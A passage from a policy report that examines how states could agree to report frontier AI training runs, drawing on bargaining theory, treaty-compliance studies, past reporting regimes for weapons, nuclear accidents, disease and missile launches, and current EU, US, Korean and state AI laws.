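Ordinary impatience would rarely bring d down to these levels, since even a government that discounted the future by 20% a year would have a quarterly d of about 0.95. The greater danger is that a government expects the contest to end soon. If it sees a 30% chance each quarter that one side will gain a permanent lead and stop caring about the other's response, d can be no higher than 0.7. Restraint then holds only if the rival detects breaches within nine months (first column) or three months (second column). The calculation also leaves out the value of the permanent lead itself, which would make cheating even more attractive.

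Fearon (1998) derives a more general condition of the same kind in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. An agreement is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, detect breaches sooner, gain less from cheating and lose more if cooperation ends. His condition depends on the product of detection time and the rate at which governments discount the future, so halving either one helps equally. A treaty has much more influence over detection time than over the discount rate.

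Reports can therefore make reciprocity work for states that information alone would not sway. Leading training runs last two to four months, so a government that reports only once a year could complete several before anyone knew. Quarterly reports, if they were true, would remove most of that advantage. Dai notes that since the mid-1980s scholars of international institutions have relied heavily on this repeated game, and have valued institutions for supplying the information that reciprocity and reputation require. Predictability and enforcement are then partly the same explanation. A state can predict that its rival will keep its word because both know that a breach would be discovered and would end the arrangement.

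The game does not show that restraint will happen. If each state expects the other to rush for ever, its best reply is to do the same, so the two need to agree on restraint and believe that the other will keep to it. Carrying out the threat also hurts the victim, because it replaces mutual restraint worth 4 with mutual rushing worth 2. A government might prefer to complain and continue its restraint, and its rival may guess this and cheat. A mistaken accusation could also destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

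Reciprocity also becomes harder to aim at a single state as membership grows. If ten states are restraining their AI development and one cheats, the other nine cannot retaliate by rushing their own development without threatening one another too. A group may therefore prefer to suspend something it can deny to one member, such as trade or access to reports.

### Why a lasting agreement can be harder to reach

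Agreements are easier to enforce when states put more weight on later payoffs (the "shadow of the future"), but Fearon shows that this can also make them harder to negotiate. States usually have several possible deals to choose from, all better than no deal but each favouring different countries. If they expect the deal to last, its terms matter for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

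He models this as a contest in which both states lose by waiting, but each holds out in the hope that the other will give way first. In one example, the better deal's gain over no agreement is 20% larger than the worse deal's, and governments discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63% chance of settling within a year. If the discount rate is 5% instead, the same formula gives an average delay of two years rather than one, and the chance of settling within a year falls to 39%.

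Fearon points to the GATT trade talks, where the main obstacle was usually who would make the last concession. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made their key offers only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. His model assumes only two possible deals, though, and he concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can split the difference in many ways. States could easily split the difference on a compute threshold because it is a number. Other issues, such as whether reports must cover models for military use, are closer to yes-or-no choices.

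His model also implies that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. They may refuse to talk, or sign something vague. Researchers who study completed negotiations will then find few worries about cheating, because the cases with the worst worries never got that far. The voluntary AI commitments that governments have made so far would fit this pattern, but they would be equally consistent with governments not wanting anything stricter.

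### Small coalitions, shallow treaties and trade measures

Even a treaty that its members keep may fail because too few states join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce. In both of his models, when many countries share the resource, such agreements achieve little more than no cooperation would.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 3.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 2.5. If all ten do so, each has a net gain of 6.5. Assume that the members of a treaty restrain themselves only if this leaves them better off as a group, which takes at least four members. With four, each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would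 stop and the leaver would get nothing. All four therefore stay. A fifth country would get 1.5 by joining but 4 by staying outside and benefiting from the others' restraint, so it stays outside.

The treaty stays at four members, and would do so even with 190 countries instead of ten. If the cost of restraint rises to 9.5, the treaty needs all ten countries before restraint is worthwhile. All ten join, since any departure would end the treaty, but each gains only 0.5. In this example, a treaty can attract every country only when each gains very little from it.

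Penalties for members do not solve this problem, because a country can avoid them by never joining. Countries also need to lose something by staying out, and Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* how trade restrictions on outsiders can achieve this. In the example with a cost of 3.5, joining means a net loss of 2.5. If each member's restrictions cause an outsider to lose 0.6 in trade, a country facing four members loses 2.4 by staying out, so it does not join. With five members it would lose 3, so it joins, and every country after it has even more reason to. Negotiators therefore need to reach five members before the remaining countries will join on their own.

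The Montreal Protocol banned its parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and it took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified. Every country eventually joined, partly because of the ban. Richer members also paid poorer ones to help them comply, and Barrett thinks these payments made participation attractive to poor countries.

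The protocol's depth is also disputed. Downs and colleagues cite studies finding that its first targets were mostly cuts that governments were already willing to make. But the parties deepened it quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and by June 1990 they had agreed to end it. The trade ban may have mattered more for keeping every party in as the demands grew than for reaching the original agreement.

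The Kyoto Protocol, a climate agreement adopted in 1997, set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Barrett criticised its negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables while neglecting participation and enforcement. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The parties later agreed that a country that missed its target must make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. This was a weak threat, because a country could refuse a target for the next period or leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

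The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own target. Governments are legally required to submit targets and report on their progress, but the agreement sets no penalty for falling short. Nearly every country joined. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

Paris did far better than Kyoto on participation, and governments joined without being threatened. It is less clear whether Paris has changed what they do about their emissions, since they can choose targets they expect to meet anyway. The comparison is also rough, because Kyoto gave targets only to richer countries and clean energy became much cheaper between the two agreements. Still, Paris suggests that a duty to report can attract almost every state without penalties if each state keeps control of what it reports about.

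### What statistical studies have found

If members of a treaty behave better than non-members, case histories leave open whether the treaty changed their behavior or only well-behaved states joined.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied whether governments accept and comply with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) rules. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, but members can put off accepting it. Simmons found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and that they complied more when other countries in their region did. She thought competition for business did more to enforce the promise than pressure from the IMF.

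Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same promise using a statistical model that allowed for unobserved features of governments, such as political will, that might lead them both to accept Article VIII and to keep trade payments free. In this model, the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that her method relied on strong assumptions. They compared states that had accepted Article VIII with similar states that had not, and still found a sizeable effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their commitments. The disagreement has been hard to resolve because neither side can observe political will directly.

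Two studies of trade come closer to measuring what predictability is worth. *International Institutions and the Volatility of International Trade* (Mansfield and Reinhardt, 2008) examines exports between pairs of countries from 1951 to 2001 and finds that membership of trade agreements made exports fluctuate less from year to year. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) studies China's entry into the WTO in 2001. Chinese exporters had already been paying normal American tariffs, but the United States reconsidered this treatment every year and could have raised their tariffs steeply. China's entry removed most of that risk. The paper estimates that this reduction in risk accounts for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

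Both studies measure effects on trade rather than compliance, and neither shows why governments joined. They show that firms respond to more predictable rules even when current tariffs hardly change. But the WTO made its rules predictable partly by allowing retaliation against countries that broke them, so the results don't show how much an agreement without penalties would have achieved.

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, reviewing 224 studies and combining the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, security and other matters mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed able to make these less successful kinds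 of treaty more effective.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for the enforcement view, and it measures treaties' effects, which neither high participation nor high compliance guarantees. But governments chose the features of the treaties being compared. They may have added penalties only where they already cared about the result, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. Or they may have added them where cheating was most tempting, which would make penalties look less effective. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes, as a management theorist would expect.

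In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?*, Koremenos (2007) found that about half of a random sample of agreements had such provisions. Agreements were more likely to include them if the parties had incentives to cheat, faced uncertainty or might later want to go back on their word. The study covers the design of agreements, so it cannot show that the provisions worked. But it suggests that governments want them mainly when cooperation is difficult, which fits the argument about depth.

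### A shallow duty and a deep one

A shallow duty might require each government to declare twice a year how many training runs above a threshold took place on its territory, grouped into broad size bands. A state would gain little by lying, so most failures would probably be late or incomplete reports. The remedies that Chayes and Chayes recommend suit such failures. Governments could agree on a clear definition of a run, use one method for counting compute, and help members that lack technical staff.

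Free riding would also be less of a problem than it is for the ozone layer or the climate. Members cannot stop outsiders from benefiting when they protect the atmosphere, but they can refuse to share their reports. An outsider would still benefit if the agreement slowed a race, but it would know less about what others were doing. Members could also penalize a government that stopped reporting by withholding their reports from it, without having to harm one another.

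Whether this penalty deters concealment depends on how much a government gains by hiding a run and how quickly its partners find out. Suppose other states' reports are worth 1 per quarter to the government, and that d is 0.9. If its partners find out after one quarter, it loses reports worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 at the time it decides to cheat. If they take two years, the loss is only about 4.3. A one-time gain of 6 would therefore be tempting only if detection is slow, while a gain of 20 would be tempting in either case.

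A deep duty would face this limit. It might require governments to report the exact size of training runs for unreleased models within weeks, or use the reports to check a cap. A state would most like to hide the runs its rivals most need to know about, and a government that expects a decisive lead will not give up that lead to keep receiving reports. The evidence from trade, the naval treaty and Hoffman and colleagues' review suggests that such an agreement would need further penalties for breaking it.

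The most obvious way to enforce the agreement would be for members to refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed outside it or broke it. The Montreal Protocol shows that trade restrictions can work when members control most of the supply and demand. But they would put little pressure on a state that made its own chips, and none on a supplier whose trading partners could not do without it.

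States could begin with the shallow duty and extend it, as they did for the ozone layer. They could then join before settling the hardest questions, and they would learn from the first years of reports where the rules were unclear. But good compliance in those years would be weak evidence of how states would behave under stricter rules. If the parties later asked for information that a government had strong reasons to hide, they would have to agree on faster detection and real penalties at the same time, and they could expect harder bargaining over both.

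## How have earlier duties to report dangerous activities worked?

Governments already report to one another about biological laboratories, chemical plants, nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and missile launches. The record of this reporting is the closest thing to evidence of how a duty to report training runs would work, and it is mixed. The United States and Russia kept notifying each other of missile launches while the rest of their arms control collapsed, but about two in five members of the Biological Weapons Convention sent no report in 2024.

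These duties apply at different times. States declare the ordinary activity of laboratories and chemical plants every year, and they report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks when they occur. They announce missile launches in advance. A launch notice is the most similar to a report on a training run because it covers a lawful event that a government has planned.

### Biological laboratories

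The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about one another's laboratories. The reports consist of six forms covering research centres and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Governments send the forms by 15 April to the Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva, which makes them available to the other members.

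A government that doesn't submit a report under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) faces no penalty. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises that a late report is much better than none. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024) notes that members disagree about whether they are obliged to report, and that fewer than half of them did so in any year until 2021.

By September 2025, 108 of the convention's 189 parties (57%) had reported that year, according to a background document from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The highest total for a full year was 113, in 2024. The unit's chief told delegates in August 2025 that the number of reports arriving by the deadline had risen from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, and that the number of parties that had never reported had fallen from 62 to 35, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *The Sixth Session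 of the Working Group*, 2025).

Few people seem to use the reports. About 65% of those filed in 2025 were open only to other members. The unit polled some 60 national officials who came to a workshop and were probably more interested than most. Of these, 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts for *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* and describe doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

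The Soviet Union's record supports those doubts. It took part in the exchange from 1987 while running a vast secret germ weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992 on one of the exchange's forms.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Members also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists, which the parties can amend. For the list of chemicals with the widest commercial use, members must declare a plant if it makes more than 30 tonnes of one of them in a year, which is the same kind of threshold as a number of FLOP for training runs.

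Governments declare the past year's activity by 31 March. They must also forecast the coming year's activity, at least 90 days before that year starts for the most dangerous chemicals and 60 days before for the others, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

When a state misses a declaration, the OPCW usually writes to it. In 2025 it wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but nothing for 2024, to ask whether they still had anything to declare, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Patient reminders seem to work when governments are merely slow. In May 2014 six members still owed their first declaration of industrial activity, and the OPCW was sending them diplomatic notes and meeting their officials. A year later two members still owed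 one, and by 2025 only Tonga did. Harsher measures are rare, but in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

The convention has 193 parties. For 2024, 90 of them declared activities, 21 of those after the deadline. Kuwait's declaration came a year late. Another 11 reported having nothing to declare, which the convention does not require. The remaining 92 sent nothing. Most of them probably have no plants that qualify, but outsiders cannot tell them apart from governments that have forgotten to declare or are hiding something.

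Compliance is better measured among only the states that had something to report. By the end of May 2025, 83 states had declared activities for 2024. If the eight states that received letters were the only ones missing, 91% had reported within two months of the deadline. This estimate is on the high side because it leaves out any state that has never admitted to having a plant.

Such figures can leave out undeclared weapons, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. They got much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. After visits in 2025, the OPCW (2026) concluded that at least two sites might have to be declared. Stratfor's *Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OPCW and the new government announced they had found dozens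 of undeclared chemical weapons.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement. By then people in several countries had spent two days under the fallout without knowing it.

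Governments wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and it took effect that October. It covers accidents whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The government concerned must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the probable cause and the weather. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary under the convention, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so.

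The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. One party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of this when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the entry *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

The Early Notification Convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. It has no meaningful reporting rate because a country without an accident has nothing to report.

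There is one known case of a probable failure to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. French and German agencies traced it to the southern Urals region, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government ever reported a release. The government that has to report an accident also judges whether it matters to other countries. Since the amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone, whoever was responsible could argue that the duty never applied.

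### Outbreaks of disease

The International Health Regulations (2005) took effect in 2007 and bind 196 states. They replaced rules that covered only a few diseases, after China had been slow to report SARS. The first cases appeared in Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003.

Officials now have 48 hours to assess whether an urgent event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these four criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments must also report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

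WHO cannot fine a government that fails to report an outbreak, but it may act on other sources, such as press reports or messages from doctors. WHO has said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. When WHO asks a government about such reports, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website, and received a reply from China on 3 January. WHO can also complain publicly, as it did in September 2019, when Tanzania would not share details of suspected Ebola cases.

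The share of notifiable outbreaks that governments report is unknown, because there is no list of the ones they concealed. Nearly all parties to the International Health Regulations file a yearly assessment of their own health systems, but these assessments are weak evidence of how they would act in an emergency. Tanzania published no Covid-19 case counts for more than a year from spring 2020.

Outbreak detection has become faster. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection* (Chan et al., 2010) examined outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the time until the public heard of it fell from 40 days to 19. Much of that improvement came before the new regulations took effect, and the spread of the internet explains it at least as well.

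### What honest reporters pay

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and visitors before it receives any help. *Impediments to Global Surveillance of Infectious Diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) describes two cases under the older rules. After Peru reported cholera in 1991 and India reported plague in 1994, other countries imposed restrictions that went well beyond what the risk justified. Both countries lost large sums in exports and tourism.

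The 2005 International Health Regulations were supposed to stop countries from imposing needless travel and trade restrictions on those that report outbreaks. A country whose restrictions go further than WHO recommends needs scientific grounds, and it must explain to WHO any measure that significantly disrupts traffic. Countries face no penalty for ignoring these rules, and dozens ignored them during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. When Mexico reported a new strain of influenza in 2009, several governments stopped flights and others banned its pork, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork. South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus on 25 November 2021. Britain restricted travel from the region within a day, and the United States and the European Union followed. South Africa's foreign ministry compared these restrictions to punishing the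 country for being good at genetic sequencing.

Suppose that a government expects foreign bans to cost it 10, and that outside help, which comes only if it reports, is worth 2. If others uncover an outbreak that it tried to hide, it suffers the same bans and loses a further 3 in trust. Let q be the probability that they find out. The government can then expect:

- if it reports: 2 − 10 = −8
- if it conceals: −13q

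Reporting is at least as good as concealment when 13q ≥ 8, or when q is at least about 0.62. If the loss from the bans is only 5, reporting is worth −3 and concealment −8q, so q needs to be only 0.375. The harsher the reaction abroad, the stronger detection must be to make reporting the better choice. Detection may have been strong enough in South Africa's case, despite the harsh reaction. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant that week, so silence would have gained South Africa a few days at most.

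### Missile launches

Radar operators who see an unannounced missile have minutes to decide whether it is an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties.

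A notice helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia's early-warning crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told the Russian authorities about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the message to the crews.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended advance notice of missile launches to more states and also covered space rockets. The code is non-binding. Subscribers also promise a yearly summary of their missile and space programmes, and Austria handles the exchange. More than 140 states have subscribed, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Only subscribers can see the notices, so outsiders cannot work out what share of launches is reported. The exchange has suffered from free riding. In 2008 Russia stopped sending launch notices under the code for a year and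 complained that the United States was not sending any.

New START, an American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, required much more detailed reporting. It capped strategic weapons, and each side had to notify the other when it moved, converted or destroyed any. They exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending them. The United States stopped sending its own in response that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

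Both governments said in 2023 that they would still announce launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 Russia used the notification channel shortly before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range. Both sides still needed to know that a launch was not an attack on them. By contrast, the notices about weapons movements had mainly helped check compliance with a cap, and they lost much of their purpose once Russia stopped accepting checks.

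| Regime | What states report, and when | To whom | If a report is missing | Parties | How many report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks; yearly by 15 April | UN support unit, for other members | Reminders and offers of help | 189 | 108 by September 2025 |
| Chemical weapons | Plants and listed chemicals; yearly, with some forecasts | OPCW | Letters and questions; in grave cases, loss of rights | 193 | 90 declared activities for 2024, and 11 declared none |
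| Nuclear accidents | Releases that may cross a border; at once | Affected states and the IAEA | No penalty; arbitration possible | 136 | No rate; one probable omission, in 2017 |
| Disease outbreaks | Events that may spread abroad; within 24 hours of assessment | WHO | WHO uses other sources and may go public | 196 | No rate; long delays in some cases |
| Missile launches | Date and area, at least 24 hours ahead (1988 agreement) | The other party; all subscribers under the Hague Code | No penalty; others may stop sending theirs | 2 (1988); over 140 (Hague Code) | Both said in 2023 that they would continue (1988); not public (Hague Code) |

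### Why governments report to some regimes and neglect others

The missile agreement suggests that governments report reliably when they get something back. Each side wants to receive the other's notices and wants its own to arrive, since it would suffer if the other mistook a test for an attack. By contrast, most members of the Biological Weapons Convention do not read the reports they receive.

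Chemical declarations do not fit this explanation well. They go to an inspectorate, and few governments have an obvious use for the details of one another's plants. Yet China, India, Iran, Russia and the United States all filed on time for 2024, although Iran missed the next deadline. Trade may be part of the reason, because the convention bars members from exchanging the more dangerous chemicals with countries outside it. That gives a country with a chemical industry a reason to join, but once it has joined it could still file late or not at all.

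The work of reporting also matters, though mainly for governments with small staffs. A third of the officials polled about the BWC spent more than two weeks preparing their country's report, according to the United Nations transcript, and about half of them wanted guidance or help. A launch notice takes only a few lines. New START's reporting system was among the most laborious ever devised, yet its two parties kept it going for twelve years. Large states can manage the work when they want to, so paperwork is unlikely to be the reason when one of them stops reporting.

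Fear of punishment explains delays in reporting disease, although Mexico and South Africa reported outbreaks despite it. It cannot explain why so many members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) fail to report, since listing vaccine factories does not lead other countries to close their borders. Fear seems to matter most when a report admits to trouble that others might not discover for some time.

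Standard forms have not reliably led states to report. The BWC has had them since 1987, and its reporting rate is still low. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, combines a standard template with a binding duty to report every year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) puts the treaty's reporting rate for 2025 at 61% of the 115 states that owed a report, hardly better than the BWC's. Late reports may still raise that rate, but the comparison gives little reason to think that a binding duty is enough to get states to report.

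Practical help may have done more to increase reporting. Since 2022 the BWC's support unit has run 55 training events, and it opened a new website for reports in March 2024. But 106 members had already reported in 2023, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), so the website cannot have caused most of the rise. The pandemic may also have made governments pay more attention to biology. According to the same briefing, simpler forms might bring in more reports but make each less valuable, while longer ones might bring in fewer. Drafters of any reporting form would face this choice. Members have barely changed the BWC's forms since 1991, and in August 2026 they were still arguing about how to handle proposed changes, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

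The difference between the two weapons conventions suggests that it helps to have a body that checks what states report. The OPCW knows which plants a state declared last year, can ask why one is no longer listed, and can send inspectors. The BWC's unit can count the forms but has no mandate to assess them. However, the OPCW has had to cut back its inspections, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to 241 inspections of industrial sites.

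The 1988 missile agreement is an exception. It works without any such body because American and Russian satellites detect the heat of a large missile soon after it leaves the ground, so each side knows almost at once if the other launched without giving notice. Radiation detectors also revealed the Chernobyl accident, but only two days after it happened. Syria kept weapons hidden for more than a decade despite inspections, because a buried store of munitions cannot be seen from outside.

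Of these factors, the chance that others will notice a missing report, through an institution or their own instruments, seems to explain the most about whether states report. But it is not sufficient, since Russia openly stopped its New START notifications knowing that the United States would notice at once. The chance of being noticed deters governments that want to look compliant, or that would lose something they value when others respond.

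### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A government that announces a missile launch is reporting on its own armed forces, but private companies hold most of the facts about frontier training runs. A government can report on them only if it has the legal power to demand information. Some officials who prepare reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have no such power over laboratories in their own country. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires members to pass the necessary laws. But by July 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, 74 members had not confirmed that their laws covered all the basic measures, according to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*. The problem may be smaller for AI, since a few companies in a few countries carry out the largest runs. For the same reason, the number of members would be a poor measure of an AI agreement's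 success, because the absence of one government that hosts frontier developers would matter more than the membership of a hundred with nothing to report.

The timing rules are harder to apply to training runs. A yearly declaration works well enough for a chemical plant, which stands in the same place for decades, but a training run is over within months. If governments reported runs on the schedule used for past chemical activity, a run that began in January 2027 could finish in April and stay unreported until March 2028. Forecasts like those required for chemical activity would come early enough, but they suit a factory with steady orders better than a developer that may change its plans within weeks. Advance notice like that given for missile launches would also arrive in time, but a launch happens once, at a known moment and in full view of satellites. A developer can pause a run, restart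 it with new data or move it to another site, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

Frontier training runs are also meant to make money, unlike a navy's missile tests, so a report on one could give competitors clues about a coming product. Many chemical companies have faced a milder version of this problem since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. They mostly declare quantities of substances whose chemistry is already public, while an AI developer would be declaring something about a product that does not exist yet.

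States might also face a different penalty for reporting AI training runs honestly. If a state reported an unusually large run, its rivals could speed up their own, or a supplier could tighten its controls on chip exports. This would discourage truthful reports much as travel bans discourage reports of outbreaks. But no government gains by inventing an outbreak, so others can usually believe a report of one. A government might exaggerate a training run to impress investors or intimidate a rival, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. Recipients of AI reports would therefore have to worry about exaggerated runs as well as undeclared ones.

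## Which reporting duties already exist in national law?

A government can pass on only what companies volunteer or what its own law makes them report. The European Union requires developers to give notice of large training runs. The United States briefly had a similar requirement under President Biden but no longer does, although three of its states regulate frontier developers. China regulates AI mainly when a company offers a service to the public.

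Much of this law therefore takes effect when a developer releases a model or after an accident. The training run may have ended months before the release, and a developer may keep a model for its own use and never release it.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

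A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition makes the notice due much earlier. A run that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady pace over 100 days crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 50, so if only the crossing counted, the notice could come as late as day 64. But a developer has to reserve computing power in advance and knows roughly how much the run will need. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should make this estimate before a large pre-training run starts. A developer that makes it on the first day must notify the Commission by day 14.

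The notice only has to include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, but the developer may argue in it that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Act also requires developers to keep technical records covering the compute, the length of training and the energy used. The Commission can ask for these records at any time.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order developers to withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models as risky.

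The Act has exemptions that matter for an international agreement. It does not cover models built solely for military or national security purposes, or research and development on models before they reach the market. A developer that has not decided whether to release a model in Europe could argue that it has nothing to notify yet. The duty is therefore strongest for commercial models, which the public will eventually see without it.

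South Korea also uses compute to decide whom to regulate. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of certain models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP to send the science ministry the results of their risk management. These results show how a developer handles risk, but they don't give the ministry early notice of a run.

### The American rule that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer than any other American measure to a general duty to report training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, including how they protected the training from theft and sabotage, who held the trained model, and how the model performed in safety tests.

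For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower. A specialised model trained with that much compute would be far from the frontier in general ability but might still help someone design a pathogen.

The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second in a single data centre to report its location and computing capacity. About 100,000 H100 chips reach that peak. A government that knows where the large clusters are can ask their owners what they use them for, even if nobody has reported a training run there.

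In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. By 15 April, for instance, a company would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that it had conducted between January and March or planned for the six months after March. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. Officials expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

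Because the reports covered planned runs, they would often have arrived before the run began. A company planning in September to start a run in February would have reported it by 15 October, more than three months early. But if it decided on the run only in late January, its report would have been due on 15 April, by which time a two-month run would have been over. Quarterly reporting therefore suits companies that plan ahead better than it suits a government worried about runs started at short notice.

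President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Because an executive order had created it, the president could end it without a vote in Congress, so a foreign government that had relied on American reports would have had little protection against losing them.

### California, New York and Illinois

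California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from the Biden order. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with that much compute. Each company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and include summaries of their risk assessments in each model report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

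Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but it doesn't have to report the start. The quarterly summaries might reveal an unreleased model, though probably only once the company is using it. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing.

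*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risk, and public bodies check their claims. California has gone further than any other US state on incident reporting, but the study concludes that it still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

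New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with the wording of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's December 2025 newsletter *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final law uses the same threshold as California's but requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. Large developers must also file ownership statements with a new office in the state's financial regulator. These filings will show which companies are at the frontier, but not what they are training.

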